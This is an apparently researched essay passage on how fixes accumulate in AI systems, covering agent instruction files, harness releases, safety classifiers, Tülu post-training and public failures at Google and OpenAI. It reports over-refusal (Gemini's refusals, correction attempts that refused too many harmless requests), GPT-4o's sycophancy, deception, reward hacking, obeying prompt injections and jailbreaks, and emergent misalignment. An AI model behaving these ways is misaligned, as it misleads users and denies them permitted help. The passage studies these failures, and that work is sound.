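SQLite and the Shuttle software kept changing for many years, and their maintainers did an enormous amount of work to keep them reliable. Most of that work went into finding errors rather than simplifying code, and testing a program's exceptions doesn't remove them. SQLite's complexity probably rose, as the law predicts, without the decline in reliability that people often expect. The two programs are therefore better evidence against the assumption that rising complexity must make a program unreliable than against the law itself. They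 don't show whether changes also became harder to make, because none of these accounts records how long changes of similar size took over the years.

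## How patches accumulate in the software around an AI model

Training can connect parts of a machine learning system without anyone deciding to, whereas the parts of an ordinary program stay separate unless a programmer connects them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), an early and influential paper from a group at Google, describes the consequences.

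### A prediction with two inputs

Suppose the shop trains a model to predict how much each customer will spend next month. It has two inputs, the customer's visits to the site (x₁) and the marketing emails they opened (x₂), both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-fitting formula, in dollars above or below the average, is

spending = 20x₁ + 30x₂

People who visit often also tend to open more emails, and the correlation between the two inputs is 0.8. If the programmer had used visits alone, their weight would have been 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 44, because it would have included part of the effect of emails. Adding emails therefore cuts the weight of visits by more than half, although the data on visits has not changed.

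Suppose email programs start opening every message automatically, so x₂ becomes noise. The predictions get worse until the shop retrains the model, and then the weight on visits goes back to about 44. If the shop sends coupons to everyone whose predicted spending is above some limit, the coupons now go to different people.

Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "changing anything changes everything". This is an overstatement, because if the inputs had been uncorrelated, the weight on visits would have been 20 all along. But inputs in real systems are often correlated, and the same problem arises when developers change the training data or settings.

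Entanglement makes patches risky. Suppose the model predicts $40 too little for charities, and a programmer adds a second model that takes the first one's prediction and learns to add $40 for them. If someone later fixes the first model's error, the combined prediction for charities becomes $40 too high. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can reach a point where improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

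Some connections run outside the model. The warehouse may start using the spending predictions to plan its stock without telling anyone, so a change to the model unexpectedly alters the warehouse's orders. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems affect each other indirectly, through their effects on the world. For example, if one system chooses which products to show and another chooses which reviews to put beside them, each learns from clicks that the other has influenced.

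The remaining debts are closer to those of ordinary software. Glue code moves data into and out of general-purpose packages, and Sculley and colleagues suggest it could make up 95 percent of a mature system. Configuration debt builds up in the settings that determine which data and options a system uses. People often test these settings less carefully than code.

Sculley and colleagues drew on experience at Google and didn't measure how common or costly these problems were. Later studies of language-model products are narrower and measure how the products' written instructions grow and what happens when developers change the code around a fixed model.

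### How a rule gets into a prompt

The quickest way to patch a language-model product is often to add a sentence to its prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to write code comments that were often wrong, so Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to write none by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes this as a deliberate tradeoff, since some complicated code does need long comments. The company also repeated some instructions because earlier models sometimes needed the reminder.

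Rules added to a prompt then need exceptions. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team gives an example in Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). The prompt told the agent always to verify changes to what users see, which makes little sense for a quick one-line text correction. The team limited the rule to larger changes, but Wu immediately pointed out that "larger" is unclear too.

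Users add instructions of their own. Many software projects now contain a file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that coding agents read before they start work. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) quotes one change to such a file, which added an instruction to stop running a style-checking script. These instructions can conflict with the company's. In transcripts of its own staff's sessions, Anthropic found single requests that contained instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and not to add comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but this took more effort.

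Most companies keep their system prompts private. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products. The evidence on how prompts grow therefore comes mostly from instruction files in public software projects.

### Adding is easier than deleting

Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, plan to sort changes to agent instruction files into the standard maintenance categories, such as corrective and adaptive, and to test whether the code that agents write afterward differs in quality. Their dataset has 2,303 files from 1,925 projects, with more than 10,000 recorded changes. They have published only the plan, and there are no results yet on growth or removal of instructions.

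In *Agent READMEs* (2025), the median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every type of file. Shanto, Islam and colleagues counted 4,297 added headings and 1,099 removed ones in 448 files, about four additions for each removal, in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026). Additions outnumbered removals in all 16 subject categories. If the counts include the creation of new files, however, part of this imbalance comes from people writing first versions.

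The most detailed study, *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026), tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in the average instruction file more than tripled over the file's recorded life, and the median file ended with 39. Maintainers eventually removed about half of all the instructions, but 67 percent of those removals happened in rewrites that cut at least three quarters of a file at once. Smaller edits removed only about 16 percent of all instructions.

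The files began growing again after they were rewritten. Chakrabarti followed 52 files and reports that they grew by 2.8 percent per change before a rewrite and 4.8 percent after it. The percentage rose mainly because the rewrites had made the files so much smaller. By his medians, a file with 100 instructions would have 27 after a rewrite and 39 ten changes later. It would gain just over one instruction per change, compared with nearly three before the rewrite.

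These results describe files that people kept editing. In Shanto and colleagues' sample, 40 percent of files had only one recorded change, so many instruction files may hardly grow.

Chakrabarti's explanation for the growth resembles Naur's account of lost knowledge. A maintainer who remembers why an instruction is there can judge whether it is still needed. Anyone else has to test what happens without it, and testing one instruction at a time can mislead. If two instructions prevent the same failure, removing either one does no harm, but removing both brings the failure back. Adding an instruction takes a minute, while a complete check would have to try every combination of the existing ones, which means 1,024 combinations for ten instructions and about 550 billion for 39.

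If this is right, people should find it harder to delete an instruction as they forget the reason for it. In smaller edits, the chance that someone would delete an instruction fell as it aged, halving about every three changes to the file. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. But they may just be correcting new instructions while still trying them out, as they do with their own TODO comments. Chakrabarti tested a related explanation, that weak instructions disappear early and strong ones survive, and found it fitted the data poorly, but the evidence is still only a correlation.

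He therefore ran an experiment in which AI models maintained a prompt over 51 rounds. They saw reports of failures but not the requirements behind them. Some could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that had prompted it. The model that carried out the tasks never saw these comments. Prompts with comments ended up 1.4 percent larger than the reference prompts, while those without comments ended up 211 percent larger. Both kinds met 44 percent of the requirements. This is good evidence that recording the reasons for instructions helps models delete them later, although the reference prompts had only about two instructions each.

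A smaller test used the instruction files of 11 real projects. Claude reconstructed the missing comments from each project's history, and two AI judges scored how well an agent then followed the instructions that applied to its tasks:

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project's own rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
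| Pruned by an AI model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by an AI model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

A file with 105 instructions did as badly as one with 27, so which instructions people remove may matter more than how many. With only 11 projects, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

As instruction files grow, they can also contradict each other. Shanto and colleagues found that 42 percent of popular projects with any instruction file had files in more than one format, for different agents. They compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject and judged that 16 percent would lead agents to behave differently. In the location-tracking program Dawarich, one file specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, and the other requires Biome. The two files usually use different headings for the same subject, so someone who updates one may not notice the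 matching section in the other. Half of the pairs covered different parts of their project, so not every difference is a mistake.

### Thirty-five releases with the same model

The harness, the code that manages a model's context and tools, changes even faster than the prompts. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), the harness Qwen Code averaged 10 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. Users often blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update. To isolate the harness's effect, the researchers ran 35 releases of Qwen Code, from version 0.0.10 to 0.10.3, with the same copy of one language model. They tested each release twice on 50 real bug repairs.

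The share of bugs repaired averaged 30.5 percent and ranged from 23 to 39 percent, with no significant trend, but token use rose. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per task, and the latest used about 668,000, or 70 percent more. Usage first fell to 217,000 at version 0.1.4. The next release appeared a day later and used 52 percent more tokens to repair the same share of bugs. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool results reach the model. Every automated test passed because the tests checked whether the code worked and didn't measure how well the agent did its job or how many tokens it used.

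Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the rising cost to an initial prompt that grew by 8 percent and conversations that took 18 percent more turns. Each turn sends the whole conversation to the model again, so the cost of a long conversation rises roughly with the square of its length. Together, these two changes would raise the cost by only about 50 percent (1.08 × 1.18² ≈ 1.5). Something else, perhaps longer tool output, probably accounts for the rest.

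The researchers also looked for the parts of the harness where changes did the most harm. They identified two, the layer that translates requests to and from the model and the code that manages its context. Changes to security and plug-ins looked safer. This evidence is weak because the researchers tested so many combinations. Ten components, nine measures of change and three outcomes give up to 270 possible correlations in each of their two analyses, and about 13 of 270 would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. They list five correlations in one analysis and six in the other. They say they corrected for the number of tests, but the listed p-values match uncorrected ones.

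The study is good evidence that many months of changes to a harness can raise its running costs without making the agent repair more bugs. It is weaker evidence of structural aging, because the researchers didn't measure whether later changes to Qwen Code took more work or caused more regressions than earlier ones. Developers also adapt a harness to new models, and a test with one fixed model would miss any benefit from that.

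### When several filters each make mistakes

Companies also patch their products with input filters on requests, output filters on answers, and routing rules that send certain requests elsewhere, for example to a more cautious model. A company may add each of these after a different failure.

Suppose three filters each stop 1 percent of harmless requests. If their mistakes are independent, together they stop about 3 percent (1 − 0.99³), and twenty such filters would stop about 18 percent. If all the filters make their mistakes on the same requests, such as any question that mentions chlorine, the total stays at 1 percent however many there are. A team that measures each filter separately can't tell which case it is in.

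Mistakes also add up over the steps of a long task. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar told Willison that in Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions against the user's request. If such a check wrongly stopped one action in 1,000, it would interrupt nearly 10 percent of 100-action tasks.

A different arrangement can reduce these errors. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, described in 2025, used one classifier for requests and another for answers. They raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. In a redesign published in 2026, a check that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the request and answer together. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05 percent. The new system still has two stages, but it blocks a harmless exchange only if both flag it. If each stage independently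 misjudged 1 percent of harmless exchanges, the system would block only 0.01 percent of them. The first stage then has to be very sensitive, because harmful exchanges it misses never reach the second.

### Cutting the Claude Code prompt by 80 percent

Prompts can also shrink. When version 2.0 of Claude Code came out in September 2025 with a new model, its system prompt went from 188 lines to 169. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), some of the deleted lines were quick fixes that the new model apparently made unnecessary.

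In July 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger cut, having removed over 80 percent of the prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". It replaced the long rule about comments, which would have needed exceptions, with a general instruction to write code that reads like the code around it, including in how many comments it has. A table could similarly replace the scattered conditions in the shop's pricing function.

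OpenAI gives similar advice. Its guide for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of internal tests and cut token use by 41 to 66 percent. Both companies are describing their own products, and Anthropic's announcement gives no scores, but their reports suggest that instructions can be removed as well as added.

Anthropic threw away less than the 80 percent figure suggests. It moved the instructions for code review and verification into separate files that the agent opens when it needs them, and put advice about tools into the tools' descriptions. Older models still get the full prompt, so Anthropic now maintains different prompts for different models. Its total amount of text may therefore have fallen much less, or even grown.

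Anthropic could make such a cut partly because it had a large set of tests to run afterward. Such tests can partly make up for not remembering why a rule was added, since they show when a deletion brings back an old failure. But they work best for common failures, and Anthropic says it originally wrote strong rules to prevent rare disasters, such as an agent deleting files. If removing one of these rules raised the rate of such accidents from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 3 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would still have about a 74 percent chance of showing none.

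## How corrective data and rewards accumulate in post-training

Developers also correct the model itself through post-training, but most companies keep their recipes private, so outsiders can't count the corrections in them. The Allen Institute for AI, however, has published the data, code and test results for several generations of its Tülu recipes and OLMo models, so readers can follow a single correction through a recipe and see how the recipe changed afterward.

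### One correction in three training stages

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) began *Tülu 3* by training a model on the data from their previous recipe and looking for skills in which it lagged behind the best models. One such skill was following precise instructions, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the old data scored 42.3 percent on IFEval, which tests this skill.

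The researchers wrote 33 sample instructions by hand. They then used GPT-4o to write thousands more, each from the viewpoint of a different invented person to reduce repetition, and to write the answers. This produced 29,980 examples, about 3 percent of the final fine-tuning data. After supervised fine-tuning on the whole mix, the score was 72.8 percent.

The correction continued in two later stages. The first was preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Lambert and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) and included another 65,530 prompts with added constraints, and the score rose to 81.1 percent. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a program checked each response, for example by counting its paragraphs, and gave a reward only if the response passed. The score rose to 82.4 percent.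 Removing this correction from the recipe would require finding it in all three stages.

Some of the gain may be specific to the test, because the generated instructions covered the same 25 kinds of constraint as IFEval. But the examples clearly did something. Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out one group of fine-tuning data each time:

| Data left out | Precise instructions | Grade-school math | Open-ended chat | Safety |
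|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 76.2 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Examples generated with invented people | 53.6 | 76.8 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Math | 70.6 | 64.1 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| Safety | 71.0 | 76.9 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Real users' conversations | 70.1 | 75.8 | 7.5 | 95.2 |

Each removal hurt the skill the data was meant to teach and changed the other three scores by less than 3 points. This is evidence against the idea that every correction disturbs everything else. However, removing one group at a time can't show how two groups interact. OpenAI ran into such an interaction in 2025, when it combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial separately.

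### Datasets added and dropped

The first Tülu recipe, from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison et al., 2023), had a single stage of supervised fine-tuning. The second, from *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2023), added DPO, and the third added reinforcement learning.

| Recipe | Fine-tuning sources | Fine-tuning examples | Training stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 1 (2023) | 7 | 490,445 | 1 |
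| Tülu 2 (2023) | 11 | 326,154 | 2 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 19 | 939,344 | 3 |

The number of sources rose with each recipe, but many of the sources also changed. Tülu 2 dropped one source and added five. Of the 19 fine-tuning sources in Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues mark only two, FLAN v2 and Open Assistant, as containing prompts from the earlier recipes. They left out a large collection of ChatGPT conversations because the people who had shared them online had never agreed to their use in training. They also removed or trimmed datasets that overlapped with their test questions, although this slightly lowered the scores. Each new recipe was therefore more like the periodic rewrite of an instruction file than another exception in the shop's pricing function.

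Adding one correction can require editing other data. Ivison and colleagues wrote 140 examples by hand so that the model would answer correctly when asked for its name or developer. Much of their other data came from OpenAI's models, so they also deleted every example that mentioned systems such as GPT-4 or Claude, to avoid contradicting the new ones. Tülu 3 uses 24 such handwritten prompts, each repeated ten times, and also filters the rest of its data.

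After Tülu 3, the recipe grew mainly by branching. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adopted Tülu 3's practices and extended the reinforcement learning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept the same three stages in *Olmo 3* but ran them separately for a model that reasons step by step and a model that answers directly, with new datasets for every stage. They also trained a third version with reinforcement learning alone. A developer who finds a failure common to all three versions may now have to correct it in several places.

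### Why correcting one answer can spoil another

Training adjusts weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, so training takes small steps the opposite way. If g_A and g_B are the gradients for tasks A and B, a step of size η that trains only task A changes B's loss by about

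−η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B is negative when the gradients point in opposing directions, and the step then raises B's loss.

Take a toy assistant with two weights. The weight w₁ counts whenever a request mentions chlorine, and w₂ is added if the request is about mixing chemicals. Their sum is a refusal score. It should be 1 for a question about making poisonous gas by mixing chlorine bleach with acid (task A), and 0 for a question about chlorine in a swimming pool (task B). The losses are

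L_A = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² and L_B = w₁²

If both weights are 0.25, then g_A is (−1, −1), g_B is (0.5, 0), and their dot product is −0.5. A training step of size 0.1 on task A moves both weights to 0.35. A's loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but B's rises from 0.0625 to 0.1225. The formula gives a rise of 0.05 instead of 0.06 because it leaves out the curvature of B's loss.

Now suppose a developer starts with both weights at zero and trains on one task at a time until its loss is zero:

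| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Refusal score for the poison gas question | Refusal score for the pool question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then on B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Then on A again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Then on B again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| On A and B together from the start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The safety correction causes over-refusal, and correcting that weakens the safety correction. The errors halve with each round, so the developer would eventually get close to the right answer, but stopping after any round leaves one of the two problems partly unsolved. Training on both tasks together solves both, because the model can distinguish the questions using its two weights. With only w₁, the model could not satisfy both tasks even with joint training, and the best compromise would give each question a score of 0.5.

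Developers who have to train in sequence can mix some old examples into the new data, which researchers call replay. Suppose the assistant is halfway through its first round of training on B, with w₁ at 0.25 and w₂ at 0.5. Further training on B alone would keep weakening the safety correction. If r is the share of old examples, each step now follows rg_A + (1 − r)g_B, and A's loss stops rising once

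r |g_A|² ≥ −(1 − r)(g_A · g_B)

Here |g_A|² is 0.5 and the dot product is −0.25, so r must be at least one third. The required share changes as training continues, and replay protects only what the old examples cover.

### Corrections that follow one another

Wang and colleagues' results show the advantage of joint training in real models. When they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model only on shared ChatGPT conversations, its score on questions in many languages fell from 43.2 to 30.5. Fine-tuning only on examples of step-by-step reasoning lowered its coding score from 28.6 to 23.7. Fine-tuning on a mix of seven datasets, including these two, raised all five benchmark scores above the original model's, though some single datasets gave better scores than the mix on particular tests.

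Later training stages can still undo gains from earlier ones. When Ivison and colleagues applied DPO to their largest fine-tuned model, its win rate on open-ended requests rose from 86.6 to 95.1 percent, but its multilingual score fell from 53.6 to 35.8. Tülu 3 then included 100,000 multilingual prompts in its fine-tuning data. It is hard to tell whether those prompts repaired the damage, because the Tülu 3 test suite has no multilingual test.

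Safety followed a similar pattern in Tülu 3. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety score was 93.1 after fine-tuning, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, while its average over all tests rose. The 70-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 94.4 to 88.3. Both scores fell even though the preference data included nearly 64,000 prompts about safety or about requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with. But an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the Tülu 2 data scored 70.7, so the Tülu 3 model of that size lost only part of its improvement over the earlier data.

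The order of corrections can also matter. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when the wording or circumstances of a request change. Researchers have proposed it as a remedy for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested it on models they had deliberately given one of four kinds of bad behavior. It suppressed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but amplified sycophancy. A model that flatters users in every situation is already consistent, and the training can make it more so. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to correct sycophancy before using consistency training. Deliberately induced faults may respond differently from those that arise in ordinary training.

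Model editing is more targeted than training on many examples. An editor calculates a small change to particular weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question. If every edit moves the weights by a distance d, then n edits in unrelated directions move them about d√n in total, and n edits in the same direction move them nd. A thousand edits therefore move the weights roughly 32 to 1,000 times as far as one edit. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and others tested two popular editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, on long sequences of edits. The models at first gradually lost earlier edits and general ability, and then abruptly broke down. A later method, AlphaEdit, first removes the part of each change that would affect a stored sample of knowledge the editor wants to keep, and it keeps working through much longer sequences of edits. In the toy assistant, this would mean changing only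 w₂, which leaves the answer to the pool question unchanged.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also affect behavior that seems unrelated to the examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that deceives its users.

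Researchers at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behavior in a misaligned model, and consistency training also suppressed emergent misalignment in Africa and Mani's experiments. Corrective data normally shows good behavior, so findings of emergent misalignment aren't direct evidence that ordinary patches do harm. They do show that a developer can't tell from the subject of the examples alone how far a correction will spread. Broad generalization can also help, since a model may then need fewer good examples.

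### Ten failures corrected by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that corrections can work without doing much other damage to a model. In the study, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, proposing training methods, trying each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sharing the results.

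The agents had to improve results on three to five tests of the same failure. The score for each test was the share of the remaining gap to perfection that a method closed, so an improvement from 40 to 70 percent counts as half. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test fails to improve. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on another test that the agents never saw.

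That breadth depended on using several tests. In a separate run, agents had only one test to improve, for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. Their best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that test, but only 2.0 percent on a second test of the same failure, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9 percent). A correction can therefore become either a general rule or one more narrow exception, and a developer who checks only the case that prompted it can't tell which.

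To catch side effects, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, grade-school math and how well models followed precise instructions. They rejected any method whose 95 percent confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below that of the original model. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this rule misses drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight of the ten selected methods, and math scores for seven. But scores for following instructions fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

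Any one of those drops could be chance, but ten out of ten is much harder to dismiss. If rises and falls were equally likely, it would happen about once in 1,000 times, though the true odds are somewhat higher because some of the methods share a model and therefore a baseline. Anthropic's summary of the study, that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", is too generous. Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserved capability, and that their rule only excludes a collapse.

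One of the agents' proposals for reducing deception suggests why models get worse at following instructions. A model trained to stop repeating falsehoods under pressure can learn to ignore all the text around a question, including instructions such as a request for three paragraphs. The agent therefore used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, and added harmless formatting requests that the model should obey.

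### Correcting all ten at once

These ten fixes don't show what happens when corrections accumulate. Each method started from an untouched model, and different failures were corrected in different models, so no model in this part of the study received all ten. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing this in two further experiments, in which twelve agents spent a week correcting ten kinds of bad behavior together in a single larger model. For each attempt, another AI played a difficult user in 548 conversations, and a judge rated the model's behavior from 1 (safe) to 10.

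The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 in a model with 32 billion parameters and from 6.54 to 4.30 in one with 72 billion. All ten behaviors improved in 116 of 340 attempts on the smaller model and in 141 of 227 on the larger one. Small trade-offs were common. For example, 135 attempts made the smaller model more willing to help with harmful projects. But only two attempts on the smaller model, and none on the larger one, made any behavior significantly worse. This is good evidence that correcting one safety failure need not bring back another, at least when developers correct the failures jointly and measure all of them.

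The improvements often conflicted with helpfulness. The researchers rejected 73 attempts on the smaller model for side effects, 69 of which increased over-refusal. The highest-scoring attempt beat the eventual winner on nine of the ten behaviors but refused too many harmless requests. On the larger model, 84 of 90 rejections involved over-refusal. In separate experiments on jailbreaks, methods that failed a similar check closed 80.1 percent of the gap on one safety test, compared with 28.6 percent for those that passed. However, compliance with harmless requests fell as low as 6 percent, below the required minimum of 58 percent.

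A developer who measured only safety would have chosen the models that refused too much. Testing models on harmless requests reveals this over-refusal. Lambert and colleagues found that training on harmless prompts that resemble ones a model should refuse, like the pool question in the toy example, helped prevent it. Even so, the winning attempt on the smaller model had a slightly worse over-refusal rating than the original (1.047 compared with 1.011 on a scale from 1 to 10) and only just passed.

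In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that brought the model to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Tülu 3 used about 300,000 preference pairs, so a small, well-chosen set may replace much of the accumulated data. But the comparison favors the small set, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing for this kind of audit, while Anthropic had to prepare the released model for everything else its users do.

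### Does each correction cost more than the last?

None of these reports measures whether corrections of similar size take more work or cause more regressions in later recipes, as structural aging would predict. The Tülu and OLMo reports give datasets and scores but not the hours or failed attempts behind each improvement. Chen and colleagues corrected failures separately or together, but never one after another in the same model, and they didn't test whether the corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

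Their agents could run the missing experiment by correcting ten failures one by one in a single model, then repeating the process in different orders. They would record how many attempts each correction took and which earlier corrections it damaged. If the tenth correction took no more attempts than the first, whatever the order, that would be evidence against structural aging.

The existing runs show diminishing returns. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the agents' combined score reached 17.13 after one day and only 21.61 after seven. On the larger model, they found their best method around the third day and did not improve on it in the next 112 attempts. The methods also became more complicated over time for all ten failures in the main experiment, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complicated ones scored no better overall. This resembles the growth of instruction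 files, where people kept adding text whether or not it helped. But the agents were searching for one good correction, and such a search would slow down even in a brand-new model as the easy improvements ran out.

Removing a correction from an open recipe is fairly cheap. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter model in 6 hours on 32 processors and their 70-billion-parameter model in 50 hours on 64. At the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, repeating that stage without one dataset would cost about $400 for the smaller model or $6,400 for the larger one, plus the cost of the later stages and the tests. Finding corrections is getting cheaper too. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) present another agent that finds and trains away safety failures with little human help. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at about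 $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

Tests accumulate along with corrections. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the problem was. It added new checks, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It also found that one of the faults involved, which it calls biased reasoning, had become less common in successive models, and it credits updated training for this.

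## Fixes to deployed AI behavior that caused new public failures

Researchers can discard a bad fix in the laboratory before anyone uses the model, but companies that patch a deployed product sometimes learn from customers that the fix did damage. A few have published accounts of what went wrong, which are useful but one-sided because each comes from the company whose product failed.

### Gemini's pictures of people

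*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) explains that, before launching the image generator in its Gemini app, Google tuned it to avoid known faults of earlier systems, such as violent images and depictions of real people. The tuning was also meant to ensure that a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, would produce people of more than one ethnicity.

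Within three weeks, people were complaining about Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and its apparent refusal to show white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gives two causes. The tuning made no exception for requests where a range of people was clearly wrong, and over time the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, so it refused harmless requests. In the first case, a rule about variety overlapped with requests for a particular kind of person or a historical setting, much as the charity discount overlapped with the shop's $20 minimum.

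Google paused all images of people in February 2024, the day before Raghavan's post, and promised extensive testing before restoring them. Raghavan doesn't explain why earlier tests missed the problem or say whether "tuning" meant further training or added instructions. His first cause is still plausible, because a rule that varies the people in every picture would produce those soldiers. The second is harder to assess, since he doesn't say what made a three-week-old feature more cautious. Google was correcting the faults of earlier image generators before it released this one, so the case is only loosely a patch to a deployed system.

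### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and effective, as it explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT then began to flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. One user reported on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medication, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

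Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a made-up example, the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user feedback scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. The primary signal starts with 80 percent of the weight and user feedback with 20, and each of three changes shifts 10 percentage points to user feedback. The honest answer still scores higher after two changes, 0.68 to 0.66, but after the third the flattering one does, 0.70 to 0.65.

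| Changes made | Weight of the primary signal | Honest answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Any one | 70% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Any two | 60% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| All three | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

A developer who tried each change alone, or even every pair, would find that honesty still scored higher. With all three, training rewards flattery.

OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those reactions included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was judging the update partly by the kind of feedback that the update had trained the model to seek. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the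 A/B test liked it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites the missing sycophancy test as a sign that the release was premature.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its postmortem doesn't report any experiment in which it removed the changes one at a time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, finds such accounts consistent with its theory but notes that they leave the mechanism unresolved. It proves that stronger optimization increases sycophancy when flattering answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. For example, if 30 percent of a model's answers flatter the user but 50 percent of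 its top-scoring tenth do, training toward that tenth makes flattery more common. Outsiders can't check whether flattering answers were overrepresented in this way for GPT-4o, because doing so requires OpenAI's reward signals.

### The reaction to GPT-5's tone

After the rollback, experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that a full solution would need larger changes in how companies develop and train models. OpenAI's next major attempt was GPT-5, launched in August 2025. OpenAI said the model agreed with users less effusively, and that its new selectable personalities met or exceeded an internal standard for reducing sycophancy (Dataconomy, *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy*, 2025).

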